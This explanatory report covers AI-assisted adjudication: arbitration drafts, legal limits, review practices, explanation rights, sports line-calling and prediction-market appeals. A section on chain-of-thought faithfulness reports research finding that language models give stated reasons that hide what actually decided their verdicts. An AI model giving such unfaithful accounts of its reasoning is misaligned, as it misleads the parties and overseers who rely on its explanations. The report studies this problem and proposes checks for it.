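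Court staff also draft decisions with AI outside official pilots. Two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025. They later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity in one case and an intern had used ChatGPT in the other, and that both drafts were issued before the usual checks.

One argument against judges and arbitrators disclosing this kind of help is that judges don't announce which paragraphs a clerk wrote. Similarly, guidance for judges in England and Wales doesn't generally oblige them to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Disclosure could also encourage losing parties to attack sound rulings. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* takes a middle position, advising arbitrators to disclose their use of outside AI tools when it materially affects the process or their reasoning.

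The comparison with clerks is weaker than it looks because a judge can ask a clerk why she relied on a case and get an account of what she read, whereas a chatbot's account may be as unreliable as its draft. Disclosure also helps the parties know what to look for. ARIHQ and Osman could make their case because the citations were obviously false, and a party facing a subtler error would have had less evidence. But disclosing that AI helped doesn't show that anyone reviewed its work, even if nominal review reassures the public.

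### What the law allows

An award that no human has signed may be unenforceable. The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on their own terms, which helps parties who chose a machine arbitrator. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that enforcement would be questionable if no human signed off on the award. The law firm Brodies explains in *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) that Britain's statute on construction adjudication doesn't require the adjudicator to be a person, but the default rules made under it and a widely used family of standard contracts do.

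A court may overturn an award if the arbitrator did nothing but sign it, though American courts could be slower than Quebec's to do so. They can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, and generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton of the University of California, Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, leaving the question open.

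From 1 January 2027, California law prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

The ban is hard to reconcile with a process in which the AI makes a preliminary decision. The AAA could reply that the arbitrator still makes the entire real decision and that both parties agreed to the arrangement. That reply will be much stronger if the arbitrator can show independent work on the case. Horton has suggested that federal arbitration law might override a complete state ban.

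The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. This includes similar systems in arbitration, but not tools for purely administrative jobs such as removing names from judgments. Developers must test the accuracy of high-risk systems and design them to keep logs and to let a person oversee them and override their output. They must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a court could formally comply without knowing whether its judges catch any.

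### Practices that make review real

The arbitrator should reach a provisional decision before reading the draft. In the AAA's process, the arbitrator would write down a winner, an amount and the main reasons before the system shows its analysis of the issues. A few sentences would be enough, and the arbitrator could write them while the parties are commenting on the summaries.

Having arbitrators record a provisional decision before they see the AI draft has some experimental support. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. Deciding first protects independence, but it improves accuracy only if reviewers can tell when to change their minds. When the draft differs from the provisional decision, the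 arbitrator should therefore write down the reason for the final decision.

Somebody also has to open every source. The AAA already tells arbitrators in its general guidance to check AI output against primary sources, according to Mondaq. Software can confirm that a case exists, which would have exposed the problem in ARIHQ, but a person needs to read the cited passage to see whether it supports the point. Contracts, invoices and emails in the record need the same check. Checking sources obviously catches invented cases, but it won't catch an argument or document that the draft left out, so the arbitrator should read the parties' submissions before the AI's summaries of them.

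Planting known errors is the most direct way to find out whether review works. The organisation puts mistakes into some drafts, such as a wrong date, a missing defence or a statement that reverses the meaning of a clause, and counts how many the arbitrators find. It must use practice cases or intercept the drafts before anyone issues them. Suppose arbitrators find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If they also corrected 6 real errors in their last 100 drafts, those drafts probably contained about 10, and 4 went out in signed awards. These figures are rough because with 20 planted errors the true detection rate could be from about 40% to 80%, and the planted errors may be easier to spot than the real ones.

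Planted errors may also make people more careful. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people were trained to run a simulated control system with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, its arbitrators get special training in reviewing AI analyses. That training could easily include some drafts with planted errors.

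Finally, the organisation should keep the provisional decision, the AI's draft, the signed award and every change between them. These records give an arbitrator something to show a court that asks who made the decision, though there is little evidence that keeping them by itself makes anyone review more carefully. They also let the organisation see how often arbitrators changed the result. A low rate of changes may mean that the drafts are good or that arbitrators aren't reading them. Checking how often arbitrators catch planted errors helps to tell which.

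The record should also name the exact model. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and platforms. They agreed on 88. In ten of the other 11, the older version found for the consumer and the newer one for the platform, apparently because the newer version was stricter about what claimants had to prove. An arbitrator reading either draft alone might well have found it reasonable. To notice a shift like that, the organisation would need to have some arbitrators decide a random sample of cases without a draft, then compare how often each side wins with and without drafts.

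## Explaining rulings and publishing the record

When a machine settles a dispute, "transparency" can mean that its operator shows the evidence, gives reasons for the particular ruling, discloses how the system works, or publishes a record of its errors. Doing one of these well doesn't make up for leaving out another. In baseball, for example, players see a picture of the pitch within seconds, but Umpire Scorecards could not find a margin of error for the cameras.

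| | Who needs it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The parties, and anyone who hears an objection | Storage, and some loss of privacy or business secrets |
| Reasons for this ruling | The loser above all | Time to write and check them, and false confidence if they are wrong |
| How the system works | Testers, and people deciding whether to agree to it | Trade secrets, and a chance for parties to tailor their cases to it |
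| The record of errors | Regulators, future parties, and people deciding whether to use the system | Constant independent checking, and complaints from people whose rulings were wrong |

A builder who has lost a claim needs to know which clause or document decided it, and he can't learn that from the system's error rate or source code. A trade association deciding whether to recommend the system to builders needs the error rate, and even a hundred well-written rulings would be a poor substitute for it.

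X discloses an unusual amount about Community Notes, its feature that lets users attach explanations to misleading posts. It releases the notes, users' ratings of them, and the program that decides which notes to show. Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) used this material in *CommunityNotes* to recalculate the status of notes on 104,966 posts, so outsiders can check whether X followed its own procedure. But the procedure measures whether users found a note helpful, so identifying errors would still require checking which notes were true.

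### Why a model's reasons may not explain its verdict

If a language model prints its verdict before its reasons, the printed reasons can't have produced the verdict. Reasons printed first can influence the verdict, but the model may already have been likely to reach that verdict when it finished reading the case. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which the company may keep hidden. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the company behind the model charged for a substantial amount of reasoning that it never showed the researchers.

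An explanation is "faithful" if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate, but not to report every internal calculation. Faithfulness is separate from legal quality, so an explanation can be faithful and reveal terrible reasoning, or be excellent law without correctly describing what produced the ruling.

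Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model reports using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models' intermediate reasoning sometimes mentioned hints that their final answers left out, but the parties usually see only the final answer. The percentages from such tests are less reliable than they appear, because they depend on how the responses are scored. Two scoring methods in that study put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

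Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed a second model one of the first model's answers and asked it to predict the answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

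(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. So the explanations seem to contain some information about how a model decides.

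However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, though its original explanation had given no sign that sex might matter. The change could have been chance, since each model answered only once, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

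Someone who judges machines by their written opinions, as Volokh proposes, might reply that human judges also sometimes choose a result and find the reasons later. This is a good reply if the opinion only has to justify the verdict, because the loser can compare the stated reasons with the contract whether or not they caused the verdict. But it doesn't help someone who wants to predict the next case or find out whether something improper decided this one.

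### What to check instead

An operator can check a model's stated reasons without knowing what happened inside it. The easiest check is to open the sources it cites. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Longer searches lowered the support rate. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79% to 17% as its limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

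These figures may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding uncited sentence, so a source that supported only the last sentence would have been counted as failing to support the others. A language model also did the grading, although people reviewed a sample. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the ruling.

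The operator can next check whether the verdict follows from the reasons by removing the verdict, giving the reasons to someone who hasn't seen the case, and asking who should win. It can also have the model apply each rule separately, since *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models' verdicts under a full set of rules could conflict with those under the individual rules.

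A reason can be true and sufficient and still mislead the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing in the United States. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. But the family also owned a suitable home, which alone disqualified them. If they reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused again.

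Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals like this, most of which had several independent grounds. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one correct ground, the applicant could not have succeeded by changing only what was mentioned. The newest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better, giving a usable explanation 92% to 99% of the time. Nearly all the weaker models improved when asked to list every ground. When another model checked the explanations, it passed almost all of them if asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong model could spot the failures if asked whether acting on the reasons would work.

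The most informative check is to change a fact the ruling cites and see whether the verdict changes. For *JPO* (2026), legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases and checked whether the model's charge or sentence moved in the direction the law required.

The tester also needs to make an irrelevant change for comparison. In Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, three small models chose between candidates and named a fact as missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant one. When only one of the two sentences led the model to choose the candidate, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often. This suggests that the stated reasons had some bearing on the choices, but the effect didn't clearly reappear in three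 other models. More seriously, a simpler check found that in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact named as missing.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed the legal rule instead of the facts. In one test, the researchers asked most or all of seven small and medium-sized models whether a confidentiality agreement contained a particular obligation, and then asked about a different obligation. The correct answer changed in 12 cases per model, but the models' answers changed only 50% to 67% of the time. The researchers conclude that a model naming a rule is poor evidence that its verdict depends on that rule.

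The conclusion is sensible, but this test doesn't show that the models ignored the rule, because ordinary mistakes could explain the result. The models were right only 58% to 77% of the time on the whole task. Suppose a model does read the obligation and is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Its two answers will differ when both are right (49%) or both are wrong (9%), which is 58% of the time.

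When a verdict has several grounds, it is also hard to interpret if it stays the same after one is removed. Reducing the housing applicants' assets wouldn't have changed the decision, yet the explanation about their assets was true. A tester should remove each cited ground separately and then all of them together. If the verdict still doesn't change, it probably depends on something the model didn't mention.

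Making the model commit to its evidence before it decides may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare pairs of equivalent summaries with misleading labels about who wrote them. Models that gave a verdict straight away changed it 76% to 85% of the time after learning the true labels. Models that first had to quote their evidence, and couldn't edit it afterwards, changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time. The second method also produced far more ties, which were the right answer here, so it may help less when a judge has to choose a winner.

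### Do reasons make automated decisions seem fairer?

Giving people specific reasons for an automated decision makes it seem considerably fairer, according to *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), an experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. The researchers recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three official decisions, on a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and the procedure on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

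Half the participants saw letters with a human signature, and the rest saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Within each half, the researchers randomly varied the explanation. Some people got only the decision, some also read that it followed "the applicable regulations", and some also read the general criteria. Two more groups got the criteria and a reason specific to the case, such as that the chosen daycare centres were full, or that the mother might have got an offer if she had considered centres further away.

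| Explanation | Increase in rating, human decision | Increase in rating, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this applicant got this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The increases are relative to giving no explanation. People rated human decisions as fairer under every type of explanation, but specific reasons reduced the gap from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. The remaining difference was statistically significant for the daycare case but not for the refugee and university cases.

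The experiment used invented decisions about other people, with clear criteria, so the effect could be different for someone who has just lost money under a vague contract. Because the researchers also wrote the reasons themselves, the experiment can't show whether people notice when a reason is false. The first row of the table suggests people are easily reassured, because a sentence with almost no information raised the ratings. An operator that surveys its users will learn whether they like its explanations, but it should test separately whether the explanations are true.

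### The ball-path animation

Unlike a language model's reasons, which may not reflect what decided the ruling, the animation of a tennis ball landing accurately shows the numbers that decided the call. But it leaves out the tracking error, so a call on a ball 1 mm inside the line looks as certain as a call on one 10 cm inside.

The picture is persuasive partly because it looks like a recording, and a player at the other end of the court cannot dispute it. This suits tournament organisers, who want the argument to end. But the picture would look just as convincing if someone had surveyed the line wrongly.

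Collins and Evans wanted error bars. A simpler alternative would be to print "too close to measure reliably" whenever the distance was smaller than the average error in tests on that surface. The call would still stand. Some players would complain more, but about a real limitation, and the tournament could point to a rule that everyone had accepted beforehand.

### Fixing the judge in advance

Disclosure is most useful to the parties before they have a dispute. In a proposal for judging bets with AI, published by the crypto investor a16z crypto, Andrew Hall suggests recording the fixed model and prompt on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders could then see which information sources the model would use before they bet, and stay out if they disliked the arrangement.

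Fixing the model and prompt in advance makes rulings more predictable and stops anyone from choosing a judge after seeing who stands to gain. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a company blog post arguing for a similar design, cites a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation into the token holders who decide disputed Polymarket bets. The investigation found that in more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter had money on the bet being decided. A model with fixed weights (the numbers that training produces) and a fixed prompt owns no bets, and its answer can't depend directly on who does.

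Even with a fixed model and prompt, the ruling can vary between runs or change with the search results. A market would have to specify when the model runs, how many times, and what happens if the answers differ, and it should save the pages the model read. It would also need a model that will still be available when a long bet ends. A company can withdraw a model it rents out before then, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it.

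The main drawback is that the model's errors are locked in too. If testers discover in March that the model misreads a common phrase, it will still judge every bet already open until December. Hall answers that traders can allow for the fault in their prices. Professional traders probably can, but this gives them an advantage over people who assumed the model would apply the rule as written.

If parties know which model will judge, they can also tailor their evidence to it. They can practise on the same model as often as they like and submit the version that does best. A bettor might also try to influence the sources the model will read. Gensyn acknowledges that models' errors tend to follow patterns that people can learn, which makes them easier to exploit than random mistakes. Hall suggests using several varied sources and starting with small stakes. An operator could also publish its standard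 and test results but choose at random from several approved models when a dispute arises. That would make tailoring harder but rulings somewhat less predictable.

A reasonable compromise is for the contract to set the judge's instructions, specify the tests any replacement model must pass, and ban changing models once a dispute has begun. The parties could then use a better model for later disputes without either side picking one that favoured it.

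### Legal rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A party to an AI-assisted arbitration may be able to rely on Article 86, but a tennis player who disputes a line call can't. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

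*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. An arbitrator's signature therefore wouldn't remove it. The date from which people can use the right is less clear. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, this year's amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, people could argue about which date applies to it.

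European data protection law gives a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. One Austrian court found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, hadn't explained the check properly, and another asked the EU court what a proper explanation would be.

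The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand how it used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her an algorithm or formula wouldn't be. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which will weigh the two sides' interests.

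The "actually applied" standard is difficult for a language model to meet. An explanation that the model writes after reaching its verdict may be clear and plausible without describing how it reached that verdict. An organisation would have better support for its explanation if it had rerun the case with the cited facts changed, recorded what happened to the verdict, and based the explanation on the results.

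### A model ruling notice

This invented notice is about a late building job, in a process where a person approves the machine's draft. It lists every independent ground for the ruling so that the builder doesn't spend money contesting only one of them.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the builder owe compensation for finishing six weeks late? |
| Ruling | Yes, for four weeks. The builder must pay £6,000, at the contract rate of £1,500 a week. |
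| Rule | Clause 12 excuses a delay if a flood caused it and the builder gave written notice within seven days. |
| Reasons | The flood closed the site for two weeks, and the builder gave notice in time. The other four weeks fail for two reasons, each sufficient by itself: late windows caused the delay, and the builder gave no notice of it. |
| Evidence | Site diary, 3–17 March; builder's email, 5 March; window supplier's email, 2 April. Copies attached. |
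| What would change the result | Proof that the flood made the windows late, together with proof of timely notice. Neither would be enough alone. |
| Who decided | The named AI model and version drafted this ruling under the attached instructions. The named arbitrator reached a provisional decision before reading the draft, then checked every source and approved the ruling. |
| Reliability | Reviewers found 9 errors in 140 recent delay rulings (6%). The model chose the same winner in all five runs of this case. |
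| Objections | The name and address of the person to contact, the deadline, and the fee if there is one. |

### A model public error report

The operator should publish a report like this every quarter, with figures from a random sample of rulings, not just the ones people complained about. Independent reviewers should decide the sampled cases without seeing the machine's answers. The numbers here are invented too.

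| | Delay claims | Payment claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings issued | 420 | 610 |
| Rulings sampled | 150 | 150 |
| Cases on which reviewers couldn't agree | 10 | 4 |
| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Invalid claims wrongly upheld | 3 | 3 |
| Error rate where reviewers agreed | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Plausible range for the true error rate | 3% to 12% | 1% to 8% |
| Sampled rulings with a source that didn't support the point | 7 | 4 |
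| Sampled cases in which a repeat run changed the winner | 9 | 3 |
| Objections received | 38 | 29 |
| Rulings changed after an objection | 11 | 6 |

Below the table, the operator should list every system failure, every change to the model or its instructions, and every known fault it hasn't fixed. It should also say who the reviewers were, who paid them, and whether it has notified the parties in the 14 sampled cases where the machine ruled wrongly.

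## Setting up appeals against a machine's ruling

On 6 July 2025, in the fourth round at Wimbledon, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading Sonay Kartal 5–4 in the first set when Kartal hit a backhand well past the baseline and the line-calling system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, phoned to check whether the system was running. He announced that it had been unable to track the point, and he ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and eventually the game, so she led 5–4 instead.

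According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, someone had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the server's side of the court for the whole game, and the system missed three calls there. The umpire, Helwerth, didn't know the tracking was off, but he had made the first two of those calls himself.

He could have done the same with the third. Under the rulebook, the umpire makes the call when the machine fails to, and the players replay the point only if he can't tell where the ball landed. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed that the umpire hadn't seen the ball properly, according to AP's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he should have given her the game. He couldn't check the television replay, which showed that the ball was well long, because Wimbledon had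 no video review.

The next day the club removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, according to the BBC's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025). The change prevents that mistake but not other failures, and a day later the false "fault" call in Taylor Fritz's quarter-final forced another replay. Bolton said that two officials should have told Helwerth the system was down. An automatic warning to the umpire whenever tracking stops would cover more kinds of failure than removing a switch.

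### What tennis players could have reviewed in 2026

Wimbledon introduced video review on six courts in 2026, with no limit on requests. Like baseball's challenges, the reviews were a check on a human official. Players could question the umpire's judgement on matters such as whether a ball had bounced twice or touched a player, according to the All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026). They still couldn't question the machine's line calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026).

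The club also put "out" and "fault" calls on the scoreboards. This helps players who can't hear the announcements, but it wouldn't have helped Pavlyuchenkova, because a missing call on the scoreboard, like a missing announcement, can mean either that the ball was in or that the system wasn't working.

The lack of an appeal is more obvious on clay, where the ball leaves a mark. At the 2026 Madrid tournament, Elena Rybakina pointed to a mark outside the line after the system had ruled Zheng Qinwen's serve in. The umpire declined to inspect it, saying she wasn't allowed to overrule the computer, according to *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026). A year earlier in Rome, an umpire did look for a mark after the system made no call on a return by Peyton Stearns. Oddo (2025) explains that this was allowed because the system had failed to track the point. Umpires at such tournaments may check a mark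 only when the system hasn't produced a ruling, so players can't use one to challenge a ruling that may be wrong.

### Six choices, and how each can go wrong

Anyone designing an appeals process has to decide who can appeal, on what grounds, by when, for what fee, and to whom, and what happens if the appeal succeeds.

If only one side may appeal, the process corrects only the errors that hurt that side. Suppose a social media company let people appeal when it removed their posts, but not when it left up a post they had reported. Its moderators could avoid nearly all appeals by removing fewer posts. Letting everyone affected appeal fixes this but brings in more weak appeals, and the winner may have to defend the same ruling against several people.

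The grounds for appeal can be too narrow or too broad. If players may object only to a malfunction, they need a way to know that one has occurred, which Pavlyuchenkova didn't have until the umpire made a phone call. If they may object to any error, the reviewer needs better evidence than the machine had. Because marks on clay can mislead, an umpire who read every disputed mark would reverse some correct calls. One compromise is to let the umpire overrule the system only when the mark is clear of the line by more than the largest error the system should make. The ITF's top grade permits no single error above 10 mm, so a larger gap would suggest a fault rather than ordinary imprecision.

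Some failures are easy to prove without measuring anything. During a doubles match at Delray Beach in 2021, the system called a ball out that was plainly in. The umpire, Fergus Murphy, overruled it and radioed the operators to check that they had set it for doubles, which uses a wider court, according to a spectator's post reproduced in Open Court (2024). A wrong setting, a missing document or an invented source should always be grounds for appeal, because checking takes a minute and the answer is rarely in doubt.

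Appeal deadlines cause trouble when they start before the loser can know there is anything to object to. In Cincinnati in August 2024, Brandon Nakashima hit a ball long against Taylor Fritz, but the system made no call and the rally continued. The system then called "stop", and video confirmed that the ball had been out. Fritz still had to replay the point, because the rules allowed a missed call to be corrected only on the last shot of a rally or when a player stopped. To get the call corrected, he would have had to stop playing and risk losing the point if the ball was in. Within days the ATP, which runs the men's tour, changed its rule so that an "out" still ends the point when officials discover it late. Long deadlines also cause a problem, because the winner can't safely spend the money until they pass.

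A price discourages weak appeals, but a flat one falls hardest on people with small claims. Suppose a party must put down a deposit *D*, which is lost if the appeal fails, and would gain *V* if it succeeds. Ignoring the time involved, appealing pays only if the chance of success is greater than

*D* / (*D* + *V*)

If an appeal requires a £500 deposit, a builder disputing £250 needs to be at least 67% sure of winning for the appeal to be worthwhile, while one disputing £50,000 needs to be only 1% sure. Setting the deposit at a tenth of the disputed amount makes this threshold about 9% for everyone. The operator should also refund the deposit whenever an appeal succeeds, so that people don't have to pay to have the operator's mistakes corrected.

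The reviewer should be a person or system that won't repeat the original mistake. Running the same model again on the same evidence is a poor appeal, and a different model may not be much better, since Kota found that language models often make the same mistakes on bets. A human reviewer should read the loser's objection and the evidence before reading the machine's reasons. The reviewer also shouldn't have a stake in the result.

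Finally, a remedy can give the loser less than the correct ruling would have. The replay favoured Pavlyuchenkova's opponent, because Pavlyuchenkova had already won the point. If she had a 60% chance of winning each point on her serve, and losing the replay would take the game to deuce, then the replay cut her chance of winning the game from 100% to about 88%. The reviewer should impose the right answer if they can establish it, and order a fresh start only if nobody can.

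### How Polymarket settles a disputed bet

On Polymarket, somebody proposes how a finished bet should pay out and stakes money on the answer. The answer stands unless somebody else stakes money against it before a deadline. If the dispute continues, holders of a token from a separate crypto service called UMA vote on the answer, and people with more tokens get more votes. A language model could make the first proposal, so this process is a plausible template for appeals against an AI judge.

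The design is attractive because it costs almost nothing when everyone agrees, and it pays people to look for mistakes. But a challenger profits only if the token holders eventually agree with the challenge. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong, but expects the token holders to uphold it, has no reason to risk a bond.

In June 2026, traders disputed the outcome of a bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a great deal of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Traders challenged two successive proposals of "No", which sent the question to a vote. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) put trading on the bet at more than $60 million and called the dispute the biggest of its kind since the one over Zelenskyy's suit.

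Polymarket had meanwhile added a note to the bet's page saying that confirmation after the deadline wouldn't count, according to Frances (2026), in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*. The token holders upheld "No". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reported that one trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the token holders had no choice because Polymarket had written the outcome into the rules. That slightly overstates the problem, since the ballot did offer "Yes", but the complaint does identify a gap in the grounds for appeal. Traders could challenge the proposed answer but not the note, which probably decided the case. An appeal body can't correct the operator if it has to apply whatever the operator adds during the dispute.

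### Voters with money on the result

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* compared blockchain records with Polymarket accounts. Over the previous year, at least 60% of active UMA voters were linked to Polymarket accounts. In at least 300 disputes, nearly one in five, a voter had money on the bet. The ten largest holders usually controlled more than half the votes, and the rules did not stop people from voting on their own bets.

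Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 bets that UMA votes had decided over four months, and found voters with active bets in 36 of them (72%). In all 36 cases, those voters' decisions matched their bets. The 72% is far above the Journal's figure, and the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. The two investigations covered different periods and may have linked voters to accounts in different ways.

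This proves a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove the votes were wrong. People bet on what they believe, so honest voters would also tend to vote in line with their bets. To find out whether money changed the votes, someone would have to compare these voters with others who saw the same evidence but had no money at stake.

A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote, and that the system spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision-maker. The foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost. The 0.2% is less reassuring than it sounds, because votes decided 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading in April 2026 alone, up from 79 contracts six months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Nine crypto whales dominate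 Polymarket disputes worth billions*. And authority isn't spread very widely if ten holders can usually outvote everyone else. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported that a lawsuit filed by July also alleges that the process is open to manipulation.

A voter known as Scout admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes he was voting on, but argued that voters with no stake spent five minutes at most on their research. He described the choice as one between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He may be right that people with money at stake know the case best. Courts use that knowledge by letting the parties present evidence, but don't let them vote on the verdict.

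The voting rules have another problem, which would remain even if no voter had a bet. UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, to push them towards the correct answer. But a voter who is 80% sure that the right answer is "Yes" and expects most of the tokens to go to "No" would vote "No" to avoid the fine. According to the Oxford Law Faculty's *New blog post co-authored by Horst Eidenmüller examines blockchain-based dispute-resolution mechanisms*, the legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel argue that this rewards people for predicting the majority instead of judging the question, so the result isn't arbitration. The rule works reasonably well when the truth is obvious, because everyone expects everyone else to vote for it, but in disputes that reach a vote the truth is often not obvious.

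A market's operators could keep the bonds but replace the voters with a paid panel whose members disclose their holdings and sit out any case in which they have a bet. Someone would then have to choose the panel, which is the kind of central authority that UMA is meant to avoid. For a large bet with a disputed result, the panel still seems worthwhile.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a right to appeal when a platform removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they have reported. Software makes many of these decisions. Article 20 requires larger platforms to run a free complaints system and bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The wording still allows software to do most of the reviewing, and a platform could probably comply while giving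 each case much less attention than a person would need to reconsider it properly.

Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the Act's first two years, according to European Commission figures in Pingen (2026), *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million contested decisions, or 39.1%. A few companies account for most of that total, and nobody outside the companies checked the figures.

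Complaints from people who report posts may succeed much less often than these totals suggest, a difference that a single reversal rate for all complaints would hide. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the process by reporting illegal content and complaining when platforms refused to act. Its complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to a parliamentary question by Arimont (2026), *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

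Users can also appeal to a certified dispute body outside the company. The platform generally pays, so even people with small grievances can afford to appeal. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and took 65 days on average. When it could examine the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The rate was 52% when platforms had removed posts and 63% when they had left up reported posts.

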